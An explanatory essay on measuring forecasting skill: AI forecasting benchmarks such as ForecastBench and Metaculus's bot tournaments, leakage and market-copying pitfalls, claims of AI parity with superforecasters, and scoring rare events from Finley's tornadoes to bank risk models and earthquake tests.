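Many real forecasters have short records. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, collected 426,909 forecasts from Good Judgment Open by 23,530 people on 441 questions. They kept only people who had made at least five forecasts with written explanations. Of these, 8% had made more than 50 such forecasts, and the rest averaged about 10 each. Because users choose their own questions, they compared each forecast with the other forecasts on the same question.

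A language model that had seen other forecasters' texts could tell the 200 best forecasters from the 200 worst by their writing alone 77% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. For the best and worst thousand, the figure was 65%. The better forecasters wrote longer explanations and expressed more uncertainty. If the ranking were pure luck, the writing could not have predicted it, so even these short records must contain some signal. Part of that signal may reflect timing rather than skill, because people who forecast shortly before a question closes know more than those who forecast early, and their explanations may show it.

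## How the track records of AI forecasters are built and compared

It can take hundreds or thousands of resolved questions to tell two good forecasters apart, and AI developers release new models every few months, so they want many questions that resolve soon. Many of the faults in AI forecasters' track records come from the shortcuts people take to get such questions.

### Questions written and settled by machine

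Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, used language models for nearly all the work of producing their 1,499 questions. They began with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, plus a long-range revenue forecast for every company in the S&P 500. AI agents with web access drafted up to seven questions from each text, and other agents added precise resolution criteria, which produced 14,073 questions. More agents then graded each question on quality, clarity and whether an agent could later look up the answer. The researchers kept only the questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left about one in nine.

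Some weak questions still got through. Outside experts read 149 of the questions, accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The expert who resolved a hundred questions by hand would have annulled only three. The named source did not publish the necessary data for two of them, and a US government shutdown had stopped data collection for the third. The researchers estimate from this sample that about 4% of the whole set needs annulling, with a range of 1% to 8%.

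Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro worked on resolving the questions. When they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, a fourth agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was brought in. The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any questions, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question allowed the source.

The hardest questions to settle were about obscure events that may not have happened, because a search finds nothing whether an event didn't happen or just wasn't reported. One question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list by the end of December. The answer was in a database that the agents had trouble searching, and the Gemini agents got the question wrong.

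Wrongly recorded outcomes distort a comparison between forecasters less than they distort an individual score. When two forecasters answer the same question, a wrong outcome changes the difference between their Brier scores by twice the distance between their forecasts. If 2% of outcomes are wrong, as in the hand-checked sample, and the forecasts are typically 15 points apart, the average difference changes by at most about 0.006, and usually by less because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. An error of that size is tolerable when the gap between forecasters is 0.05, but not when a developer is looking for an edge of 0.005 over a market.

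The errors could be more one-sided if the same model both forecasts and resolves. Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score on these questions, 0.134, against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.179 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. (Answering 29% every time would have scored 0.207.) If Gemini misreads a source in the same way when it forecasts and when it resolves, the mistake improves its score. Errors on 2% of the questions could explain its whole lead over GPT-5 only if the two models' forecasts were nearly 40 percentage points apart on those questions and every error favoured Gemini, so most of the lead is probably real.

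The 1,499 questions also contain less information than 1,499 independent questions would, because some of their outcomes are related. Of these questions, 121 are about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and 84 are about hurricanes and other extreme weather. One question asks whether the Atlantic season will have at least 15 named storms and another whether it will have at least four major hurricanes, and a warm ocean could make both more likely.

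### Why tests on past events are unreliable

The questions took about three months to resolve. To get results sooner, a developer can give a system a date in the past, restrict it to information from before that date, and ask it about events whose outcomes are already known. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes start-ups that re-run their systems on old questions this way to see which changes in instructions or data would have improved the forecasts. The method only works if the system has not been exposed to the outcomes.

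Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe how that knowledge leaks in. Some leaks come from the choice of questions. One of their examples is a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that if the question has already been resolved, the answer must be no.

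They found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. Suppose a forecaster would normally lose 0.15 per question but loses nothing on the flawed questions because it can infer their answers. Its average improves by about 0.006 on the first dataset and by 0.015 on the second, and 0.015 is also Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5. Using a question only if every possible answer could be known by the time of the test avoids the flaw but leaves fewer questions.

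Questions that a language model writes from old news articles are often ones nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset, for example, asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that dataset consists of such questions, though they say the judgement is subjective. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts in them.

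Searches restricted to past dates can also leak later information. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Filtering out such pages does not fully solve the problem, because today's search engine ranks even old pages by what has since turned out to matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to dates before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

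A model may also remember the outcome from its training. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but they mean it as a guide for users and do not guarantee that the model knows nothing later. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing when President Biden met President Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They add that the press had already discussed a November visit in October, so the model may have guessed. They recommend a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release, since a finished model cannot have trained on later events. (Training a model only on old text would be another way out.)

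By that standard, the Gemini 3 Pro result has a small weakness. Google released the model near the end of 2025, and the questions could resolve at any time from 15 October. Bosse and colleagues gave it research that GPT-5 had done in October and told it a false date. This addresses leaks through search but cannot rule out that the model saw some answers in training, though nothing in their results suggests that it did.

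Small differences in timing matter even without leakage. The same researchers tested whether Gemini 3 Pro forecasts better if another model first researches several narrower sub-questions. On 500 questions, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of random resamplings of the questions. But the sub-questions were researched two days after the main research, so part of the gain may have come from the extra news.

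Leakage can also make a model look better than it is when it is compared with human forecasters. Many test questions come from public forecasting sites, where people post probabilities and reasons for months or years. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, users have been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that has read such a page, in training or through search, can match the human forecast by repeating it.

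### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The safest test is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench. According to *The copier line*, each round has 500 questions, half dataset questions and half market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices on Yahoo Finance, US economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

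Because ForecastBench runs in successive rounds and developers keep entering new systems, entrants answer different questions. Their raw scores are not comparable, since one round may have mostly near-certain questions and another mostly close calls. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price and subtracts this from the forecaster's squared error.

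For example, suppose one system scores 0.10 on questions where the market price scores 0.08, and a later system scores 0.12 on questions where the market scores 0.13. The earlier system has the better raw score, but the later one ranks higher because it did 0.01 better than the market and the earlier one did 0.02 worse.

Where there is no market price, one can estimate a question's difficulty from the entrants' scores. Suppose system X beats system Z by 0.04 on the spring questions, and system W beats Z by 0.03 on the autumn questions. X then scores an estimated 0.01 better than W, even though they never answered the same question. A two-way fixed effects model makes these comparisons for all entrants at once. It gives each forecaster a skill level and each question a difficulty level, using the values that best fit the scores.

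Both methods assume that forecasters' leads do not depend on how hard the questions are. *The copier line* tested this on 423,396 resolved market forecasts and found that leads do depend on difficulty. When the market's error was larger on one question than on another, the average entrant's error was larger by only about two thirds as much. An entrant that happened to face hard questions would therefore look better than it was. The distortion is smaller among strong forecasters, and correcting for it changes the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

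The institute publishes the results as an index on which higher is better and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. The index adds the average difficulty of all the questions back in, so old scores change when the pool of questions changes. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Readers can safely compare two entrants' indices from the same day, but not an April index with an August one.

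New systems appear on the main leaderboard 50 days after submission. By then, according to *The copier line*, the stability of the rankings on market questions has largely leveled off, and about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stay there. A preliminary leaderboard lists systems after at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, which typically takes about ten days.

### The claim of parity

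The human forecasts in ForecastBench come from one exercise on 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a set of questions that included 90 from markets. By August 2026, 57 of the 90 had resolved. On those 57, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.083, which was 0.017 better than the market price's score of 0.100.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI systems with this record. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters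 on the preliminary leaderboard. The institute thinks market questions are in some ways the better test, because dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data, which suits language models.

The institute calculated one-sided p-values, each the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed between equally accurate forecasters. The values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, all above the usual threshold of 0.05.

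But failing to find a significant difference between two forecasters does not show that they are equally good, because almost any two forecasters are hard to distinguish on a short record. In the ten-question example, A's lead over B was not significant either, but it would be wrong to conclude that B forecasts as well as A.

On the market questions in *The copier line*, Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 (95% interval about 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (about 0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's system was therefore about 0.005 ahead of the superforecasters, but when the two intervals are combined, its true position could be anywhere from 0.020 behind them to 0.029 ahead. Both distances are larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

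To show equality, analysts would have to choose beforehand a gap small enough to ignore, say 0.005, and then show that the whole range lies within it. That would take more than 20 times as many resolved questions on each side. The superforecasters answered only 90 market questions, so waiting for more of them to resolve will not be enough.

The institute acknowledges in its post that it last collected human forecasts in 2024, that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

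### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a snapshot of human forecasts from two years earlier. The difficulty adjustment answers part of this objection because it measures each side against the market prices of its own time. But it works only if the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If prices have become more accurate, perhaps because AI systems now trade in the market, the same lead over the market would be a greater achievement in 2026.

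Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news comes in. Experiments by the Good Judgment Project found that teams did better than individuals. Taking the median of 39 people's forecasts cancels out many individual errors, but the result does not include what they would have learned by talking to each other. ForecastBench therefore seems to compare AI systems with a weaker version of superforecasting than clients buy.

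The company adds that some market questions are really dataset questions, because they can be settled from sports or climate databases. Examples are whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Clients ask less clear-cut questions. This difference limits what a good score shows about AI systems and about the superforecasters.

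The company's most serious objection is that AI systems may score well by copying accurate market prices, which requires no forecasting ability. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, and the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

*The copier line*, whose author writes under a pseudonym, examines this objection in detail. The institute's post confirms the p-values, caveats and 50-day wait reported in the paper, but the paper's account of the scoring comes from the author's own reading of the benchmark's code and data. ForecastBench runs its own simple models twice on the same questions, with and without the price in the prompt. The typical score, converted from the index to a loss, was 0.235 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 0.102 with it. Submitting the price unchanged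 would have scored about 0.085, so the simple models got most of their accuracy from the price but lost some by departing from it.

Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. *The copier line* describes the benchmark as the price shown to entrants, but it also reports that the scores subtract the squared error of a newer price, from the day the forecasts were due. The newer price has an average loss of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so an entrant that copied the older price would fall 0.008 behind the benchmark. Some of the 442 may have done significantly worse because of this gap. Measured against the older price, 204 of the 273 systems on the public leaderboard still did no better than copying it would have.

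Cassi's system beat even the newer price by a margin that is unlikely to be luck, so copying does not explain its result. The superforecasters could also see the older price, and some of their written explanations refer to it. On the evidence so far, both added information to the market's forecast, but it is unclear which added more.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system only matched the market, and according to its explanations, it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment contrasts this result with its superforecasters' record on rate decisions, but the test covers little more than a dozen meetings.

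The institute announced a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026. That will remove the two-year gap, but Good Judgment expects the other problems to remain unless the format also changes. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which forecasters can update their forecasts on questions that decision makers propose.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has compared people and machines more directly. Its benchmark, FutureEval, includes tournaments in which developers enter automated forecasters, or bots. In each of six seasons, Metaculus also hired Pro Forecasters, people with excellent records on the site, to answer some of the same questions in the same weeks.

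In Spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. The questions covered topics such as Tesla's deliveries and global temperatures, and resolved between January and May. The Pros had three days for each question. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

Metaculus combined the Pros' answers into a team forecast, usually the median, and did the same for ten bots. It chose the ten by their scores on questions the Pros had not answered, so luck on the shared questions did not affect the choice. But the bots had the advantage of answering last, when they could use the latest news.

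The head-to-head score is the Pro team's log loss minus the bot team's, averaged over the questions and multiplied by 100. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
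| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores for all six seasons. The Summer interval in the table was calculated from the p-value of 0.935 reported there for that season.

A gap in scores can be expressed as how far off a forecaster would have to be, on events that are really fifty-fifty, to fall behind by the same amount. The gap in the second quarter of 2025 corresponds to being wrong by about 29 percentage points on every question, the gap in Spring 2026 to about 8 points, and the gap in Summer to about 4.

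The improvement between mid-2025 and Spring 2026 is about four standard errors, so luck is a poor explanation for it. The change from Spring to Summer is well within the range of luck, as Wilson says. Summer has the smallest gap, but Spring gives better evidence of equality because its interval is much narrower. Even the Spring interval allows the bots to be behind by as much as a forecaster who is 15 points off on fifty-fifty events.

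The Pros won every season, but in the last two the margin was too small to be significant. In Spring they did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in Spring, but only four did in Summer.

These results are for the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the Summer tournament scored −12.08 against the Pros, far behind the team of ten. Metaculus also runs its own bots, which search the web and then give a language model a fixed set of instructions. The best of them came 18th in Spring. In every earlier season, at least one had finished in the top ten, though in Fall 2025 only a modified version did.

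Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information. Comparing AI systems with the Pros may therefore be closer to comparing them with people who use AI than with people working without it.

On some Metaculus questions with whole-number answers, bot makers raised their scores by placing thin spikes of probability on the whole numbers. The Pros, who had to draw their forecasts on a screen, could not easily do the same. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format in which the spikes bring no advantage.

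### Winning the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to both people and AI systems. The contest that ended on 5 September 2026 had hundreds of entrants. An AI won for the first time, and AI systems also took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times.

A Cup has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. That is too few for the winner of a large field to reliably be one of its best forecasters. Preseen's system finished third in the Spring Cup but outside the top five in the next one.

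Taking three of the top five places is better evidence, but its strength depends on what share of the serious competitors were AI systems. If the order were pure luck, AI systems would take at least three of the top five places less than 1% of the time if they made up a tenth of the serious competitors, and about 16% of the time if they made up three tenths. Systems built on the same few language models also tend to make similar forecasts, so they do well or badly together, which makes a cluster near the top more likely.

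The size of the field is also misleading, because the ranking rewards people who keep answering questions and most entrants don't. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the Spring Cup, which put it in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was 33rd among those too.

Reports of betting profits need the same caution. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the site's history. With a huge number of traders, luck will contribute a lot to the best returns. FutureSearch's 6% gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio is more ordinary, but a few months of trading cannot show whether it came from better forecasts.

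Telling the Future compares these tournament placings to exhibition results, even though its author works with one of the competing companies and so had an incentive to make stronger claims for them.

### Where AI forecasters stand on ordinary questions

As far as anyone can measure, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or a few months. The strongest evidence is the Metaculus comparison, because both sides answered the same questions in the same weeks and the bots could not copy the Pros. ForecastBench has many more questions but a much weaker human baseline.

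Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, goes a little further and says that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. This claim does not cover conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened. An AI won the Cup, but no head-to-head test has shown a significant AI lead over a team of top forecasters. The article also estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

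In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass its Pros by mid-2027, but such a lead may be hard to prove. The tournament runs three times a year (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). Even if every season were as precise as Spring 2026, it would take six or seven seasons to have an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of 2 points. That is at least two years, and by then the developers would have replaced the models several times.

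## What a track record says about rare events

About three in ten of the yes-or-no questions on a site like Metaculus come out yes, so a few hundred of them include plenty of events. Many of the forecasts that matter most are about events that happen once in a thousand trials or less, such as a record temperature in one place on one day, or the failure of a control system in a given hour. There may be a great many trials, but the event doesn't occur in nearly all of them, and each trial without an event gives very little information.

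### Counting quiet trials

Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If the event hasn't happened in n trials, we can therefore rule out probabilities above about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 trials without the event, the upper bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. The bound doesn't show how far below it the true probability lies, since 300 trials without the event would be unsurprising if the probability were 0.1%, 0.01% or zero.

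Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% on every question and another says 1%. Each time an event doesn't happen, that outcome was 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, times as probable under the lower forecast. It takes about 331 such outcomes for these factors to multiply to 20, the level needed to declare a winner in the betting test for a growing record. If 0.1% is the right figure, there is a 72% chance that none of the 331 events happens. Otherwise at least one does, and a single event favours the forecaster who said 1% by a factor of ten, which cancels the evidence from about 254 questions without an event.

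The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. When the event doesn't happen, the first forecaster loses 0.0001 and the second loses 0.000001, a difference of about 0.0001 per question. Someone who says 62% instead of 60% about a single event that happens gains 0.0156, as much as the 0.1% forecaster gains over the 1% forecaster from 158 questions where the event doesn't happen. Under the log score, moving from 60% to 62% is worth fewer than four such questions. If rare events matter, it is better to keep a separate record for them than to average them in with ordinary questions.

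The precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of events, not the number of trials. If an event has happened k times, the estimate of its rate has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, which is 50% after four events and 10% after a hundred. Detecting that an event is twice as likely as the forecaster says, using a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, requires enough trials to expect about nine events at the stated probability and 18 at the true one. That means about 900 trials for a stated probability of 1%, and about nine million for a stated probability of one in a million.

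### Finley's tornadoes

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army's weather service, published the results of an experimental tornado forecasting programme. According to NOAA, the American weather agency, he issued 2,803 forecasts, of which 100 were for tornadoes, and claimed that between 95.6% and 98.6% of his forecasts were correct.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
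| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time overall. Had he forecast "no tornado" every time, he would have been right 98.2% of the time. Critics responded within months. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of the dispute by the meteorologist whose split of the Brier score separates calibration from discrimination, treats it as a landmark in the development of forecast verification.

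Finley's forecasts were still 36% better than chance on a standard skill score, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from the Australian research centre CAWCR. It also gives an odds ratio of about 45, which means the odds of a tornado were about 45 times as high after Finley forecast one as after he did not. The example wrongly describes this as odds of 45 to 1 that a forecast tornado would arrive, but 72 of the 100 tornadoes he forecast never came.

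A proper score does not automatically repair the mistake. If we read Finley's forecasts as 100% and 0%, his Brier score is 0.034, worse than the 0.018 for "never", because his forecasts were miscalibrated. Reading "tornado" as 28% and "no tornado" as 0.85%, the rates at which tornadoes followed, improves his score to 0.015, which is better than both "never" and giving the base rate of 1.8% every time. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the correction uses the same outcomes as the score. The log score penalizes "never" more heavily, since a forecast of 0% gets an infinite loss when the first tornado occurs.

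Suppose a precaution costs a fixed fraction of the damage it would prevent in a tornado. Taking it only when Finley forecast a tornado was cheaper than never taking it if the fraction was below 28%, and cheaper than always taking it if the fraction was above about 0.9%. Many farmers must have had costs between those limits. But according to NOAA, General William Hazen ended the forecasts in 1887 because he believed a prediction would do more harm than the tornado itself.

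### Scoring only the disasters

Finley's measure counted thousands of quiet days in his favor. Journalists and courts tend to make the opposite mistake and examine a forecast only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, list this trial alongside newspaper profiles of economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that when forecasts are examined only after disasters, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy.

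If people check earthquake forecasts only after an earthquake, a forecaster who gives a probability q loses (1 − q)² when one happens and nothing when one doesn't. She minimizes her loss by forecasting 100% every day. Leaving out the days without earthquakes gives them a weight of zero, and multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes to show how badly this can fail. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a well-informed forecaster could see and a part that nobody could, which accounted for two thirds of the variance. The perfect forecaster always predicted the visible part. Another saw neither part and always predicted the long-run average. An "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast, although outcomes were rarely more than 2 away from the average.

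| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is ten times worse than the perfect forecaster over all cases but better on the largest 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes are large mainly because the unseen part happened to be large. They average about 2.1, and the extremist's typical prediction for them, about 3.2, is closer than the perfect forecaster's, about 0.7.

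The same reversal appeared in real data when Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the quarters with very weak growth, about a tenth of the total, a simpler model beat the one that was best overall. In the restricted comparison for inflation, every model even appeared worse at forecasting the current quarter than at forecasting a year ahead, although forecasts should be more accurate at shorter range.

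This selection can mislead even when everyone is honest. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday, prompting someone to ask whether the demand forecast was any good. Demand was unexpectedly high on most such days, so even a calibrated forecast will seem to have been too low.

The effect is strongest for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and recessions. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster won even on the extreme cases when the visible part explained nearly all of the variation. But selecting cases by their forecasts, as a reliability diagram does, is safe.

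### Threshold-weighted scores and their limits

It is reasonable to give extremes more weight, but selecting cases by outcome is the wrong way to do it. When the forecast is of a quantity, a proper way is to use a threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score. The ordinary score adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, and the weighted version multiplies each of them by a weight that the organiser fixes in advance. If only rainfall above 100 millimetres matters, the thresholds below 100 get a weight of zero.

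Every case still counts, including the dry days, because a forecaster who gave heavy rain a 40% chance on a dry day loses 0.16 at that threshold. A sum of proper scores with fixed weights is also proper, so forecasters still do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. In the simulation, weighting only the thresholds that the largest 5% of outcomes exceed gives the extremist a loss of 0.575, against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster.

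But the forecaster who always gave the long-run distribution scored 0.019 on the same measure, almost the same as the perfect forecaster. Weighting changes which errors count, but it doesn't add extreme events to the record. A single yes-or-no question has only one threshold, so the weight just rescales the score, and telling a 0.1% forecast from a 1% forecast is as hard as before. Lerch and colleagues found that tests using weighted scores were seldom better than tests using ordinary scores at identifying the better forecaster.

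A worse problem arises when no outcome in the record exceeds the threshold. The loss at each threshold is then the square of the probability that the forecaster gave to exceeding it, so the forecaster who gave the lowest probability gets the best score. Finley's problem can therefore occur even with a proper score. Lerch and colleagues simulated 100 outcomes from a distribution in which extremes are fairly common, and compared a forecast that partly allowed for them with one that did not. As they raised the threshold, the tests picked the better forecast less often, and some began to favour the worse one.

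### How regulators test banks' models

A bank that trades shares and bonds estimates each day how much it could lose by the next, usually as a 99% limit that losses should exceed on only 1% of days. Since this limit determines how much capital the bank must hold, the bank has a reason to set it too low. To address this, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international banking standards, introduced a simple test in 1996. Supervisors count the exceptions, the days on which losses exceeded the limit, over the last 250 trading days, or about a year. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The capital requirement rises with the number of exceptions in the yellow zone, and in the red zone it is a third higher than in the green.

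The binomial distribution gives the chance of each result, if exceptions are independent:

| True rate of exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

If a model sets its limit so low that losses exceed it twice as often as they should, it still has a 44% chance of staying green for the year. Moving the boundary would not help much. If four exceptions were enough for the yellow zone, the faulty model would stay green only 26% of the time, but about a quarter of correct models would turn yellow. Over 250 days, the expected number of exceptions is 2.5 for a correct model and 5 for the faulty one. Telling them apart reliably requires expected counts of nine and 18, which would take 900 days. That is more than three and a half years of trading, and by then the bank would probably have changed its model.

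The zones are a compromise about whom to penalise. They are quite good at catching a model that is wrong by a factor of four or five, but they provide little information about the losses that bankrupt banks. A year with no exceptions only bounds the daily exception rate below 3/250, or 1.2%, which doesn't even rule out the 1% the model predicts.

The count also checks only calibration, which a bank can achieve without knowing anything about its risks. If it reported an enormous limit on 99 days and a limit near zero on the hundredth, losses would exceed the limit about 1% of the time. Such a bank would be easy to spot. A limit that reacts too slowly to a crisis is harder to detect, because the yearly total of exceptions stays acceptable even though they come in clusters. Lerch and colleagues mention a proposal to compare each bank's limits with those of a rival model under a suitable score.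 That would reward banks for setting limits that follow the risk from day to day, though a one-year comparison would also include few exceptions.

### Pooling the world's earthquakes

Seismologists cannot wait for enough large earthquakes on one fault, because a fault that breaks every 150 years takes 2,700 years to produce 18 of them. But the world has roughly 15 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more a year on average, so forecasters can get more trials by testing one method in many places at once. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international programme that began in 2007, runs tests of this kind.

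Its standard design divides a region into small cells of latitude, longitude and magnitude. Before the test begins, each forecaster states how many earthquakes they expect in each cell. The testing centre keeps the forecasts so that nobody can adjust them later, and compares them with an earthquake catalogue that the organisers chose in advance. The comparison uses the likelihood of the catalogue under each forecast, which is effectively a log score.

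MacKay describes a simple score of this type for a forecaster who states the probability q of an earthquake in each period. Written as a loss, it is q when nothing happens and q − ln q when an earthquake comes. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is q − p ln q. Its slope with respect to q, 1 − p/q, is zero only at q = p, where the expected loss is lowest, so the rule is strictly proper. If the true probability is one in a million, a forecaster who says one in ten to be on the safe side loses 0.1 in every quiet period. If an earthquake does come, she loses 2.4, compared with 13.8 for someone who said one in a million. MacKay would forbid a forecast of exactly zero, which would have no loss in quiet periods but an infinite loss if an earthquake came.

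The programme grew out of an experiment in California. Seismologists submitted 17 forecasts of where earthquakes of about magnitude 5 and above would strike between 2006 and the end of 2010, and 31 such earthquakes followed. The most successful forecast smoothed the locations of thousands of small earthquakes and assumed that larger ones would strike in the same places. The finding is modest but informative, because the forecasters could not have known the outcomes and a more elaborate theory could have done better.

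Earthquakes set off aftershocks, so 31 earthquakes are not 31 independent trials. A method that puts the main shock in the right place scores better on the aftershocks too. Tests that treat earthquakes as independent also underestimate how much the yearly total varies, so they can reject a reasonable forecast after one busy sequence.

Pooling also assumes that a method's errors are similar across regions. If a method is good around the Pacific, where most large earthquakes happen, its worldwide score will be good even if it fails in central Italy. People in L'Aquila therefore can't use the worldwide score to judge how well the method works there. Scores can be reported by region, but each is then based on only that region's few earthquakes.

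### AI weather models and broken records

Weather forecasters have far more trials. Physics-based weather models solve equations for how the atmosphere moves, while AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. The AI models are much faster, and the best of them now get better average scores than the physics-based ones. But they may do badly when the weather goes beyond anything in the data they learned from.

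In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind speed at a place on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. Most of the AI models had trained on data from those years. The final version, published in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counts 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A heat record occurred in about one in 1,100 combinations of place and time, so the events are rare at any one place but numerous overall.

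Across all weather, two of the three main AI models forecast temperature better than HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physics model, at most ranges, and all three forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every range. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated the extremes. The further the weather went past the old record, the more they underestimated it, as if their forecasts were held near the most extreme values in their training data. The same pattern appeared in 2018. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), one of the researchers concluded that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

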